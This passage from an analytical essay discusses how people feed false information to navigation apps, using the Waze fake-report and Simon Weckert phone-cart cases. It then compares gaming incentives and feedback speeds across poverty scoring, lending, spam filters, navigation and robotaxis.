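Navigation apps estimate traffic from drivers' reports and the movements of their phones, so anyone with a phone can affect the estimates. In 2016, The Washington Post described a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, whose street had filled with drivers following Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. He reported fake accidents and speed traps, hoping Waze would send the drivers elsewhere. After about two weeks, the app blocked him.

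Waze responded to such complaints by saying that other users soon correct false reports. That is plausible on a busy street, where many users drive past the supposed accident at normal speed. The resident's story shows that people tried to mislead the app and that Waze could catch someone who did it repeatedly. It does not show how many drivers took another route because of him.

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart full of smartphones through Berlin. Google Maps appeared to count the phones as slow cars and marked nearly empty streets in red, its colour for heavy traffic. Weckert said this also sent cars along other routes.

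Google replied, jokingly, that Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet recognise a wagon, and that such projects helped improve the service. It did not deny that the trick had worked or announce a specific fix. The evidence for the false jam is Weckert's own edited video, which does not measure how many drivers changed their route.

Both cases differ from the concert example in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, where drivers cause a jam by following the app's advice but are not trying to influence the app. The resident and Weckert gave the app false information about a road, just as a false obstacle gives a car false information about what is ahead.

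### How driving compares

| Setting | Cost of one attempt | How soon the person sees the result | How soon the designer can respond | Usual harm from one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian poverty score | Almost nothing for an official | At once, if they know the formula | About five years in practice | Aid goes to the wrong family |
| Phone-based lending | Some changed habits and a loan application | Often the same day | Weeks or months, after seeing who repays | The lender loses a small loan |
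| Spam filtering | Almost nothing | Minutes | Hours or days | An unwanted email, or a lost legitimate one |
| Navigation | A few taps on a phone | Minutes | Minutes, if other drivers pass | A short detour |
| Robotaxis | Nothing, apart from the risk of injury | Seconds | Weeks or months | A delay, or a serious injury |

Most of these times are rough estimates, but they differ greatly between settings. People on the street learn about a robotaxi faster than applicants learn about a lender, because they can see at once whether the car stops. They also don't need to be given a formula. In Kenya, people who knew only the goal often changed the wrong behaviour, but a pedestrian can learn the relevant part of the rule by watching a few Waymos give way.

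A spammer can send a million messages and lose nothing if a filter blocks them all, but a pedestrian who wrongly expects a car to stop may be killed. This risk helps the company because it probably discourages many people from testing the cars at speed, though it does little to deter someone from putting a cone on a stationary one.

Email companies also get better information about their failures than robotaxi companies do. Users report the spam that gets through, and each report gives the company a new example to train on. Lenders eventually find out who failed to repay. But when a driver cuts in front of a Waymo and the car brakes safely, there may be nothing to report, and the company may never find out whether the driver pulled out by mistake or because they knew the car would wait.

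Robotaxi companies are also slower to change their models. Waymo finished correcting its school-bus fault almost three months after introducing it. Because a robotaxi company usually has to move first, it would gain more than an email company from predicting people's responses before a release, as the researchers in Kenya did. It could measure those responses safely by paying people to step in front of its cars in a simulator rather than on the road.

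Much of the difference in speed comes from how much harm an error does. Google can try a new filter on real email because a mistake usually means that someone loses a few seconds or misses a message, and it advertises a filter that may fail one time in 1,000. A robotaxi that mistook one pedestrian in 1,000 for a prankster and kept driving would soon kill someone.
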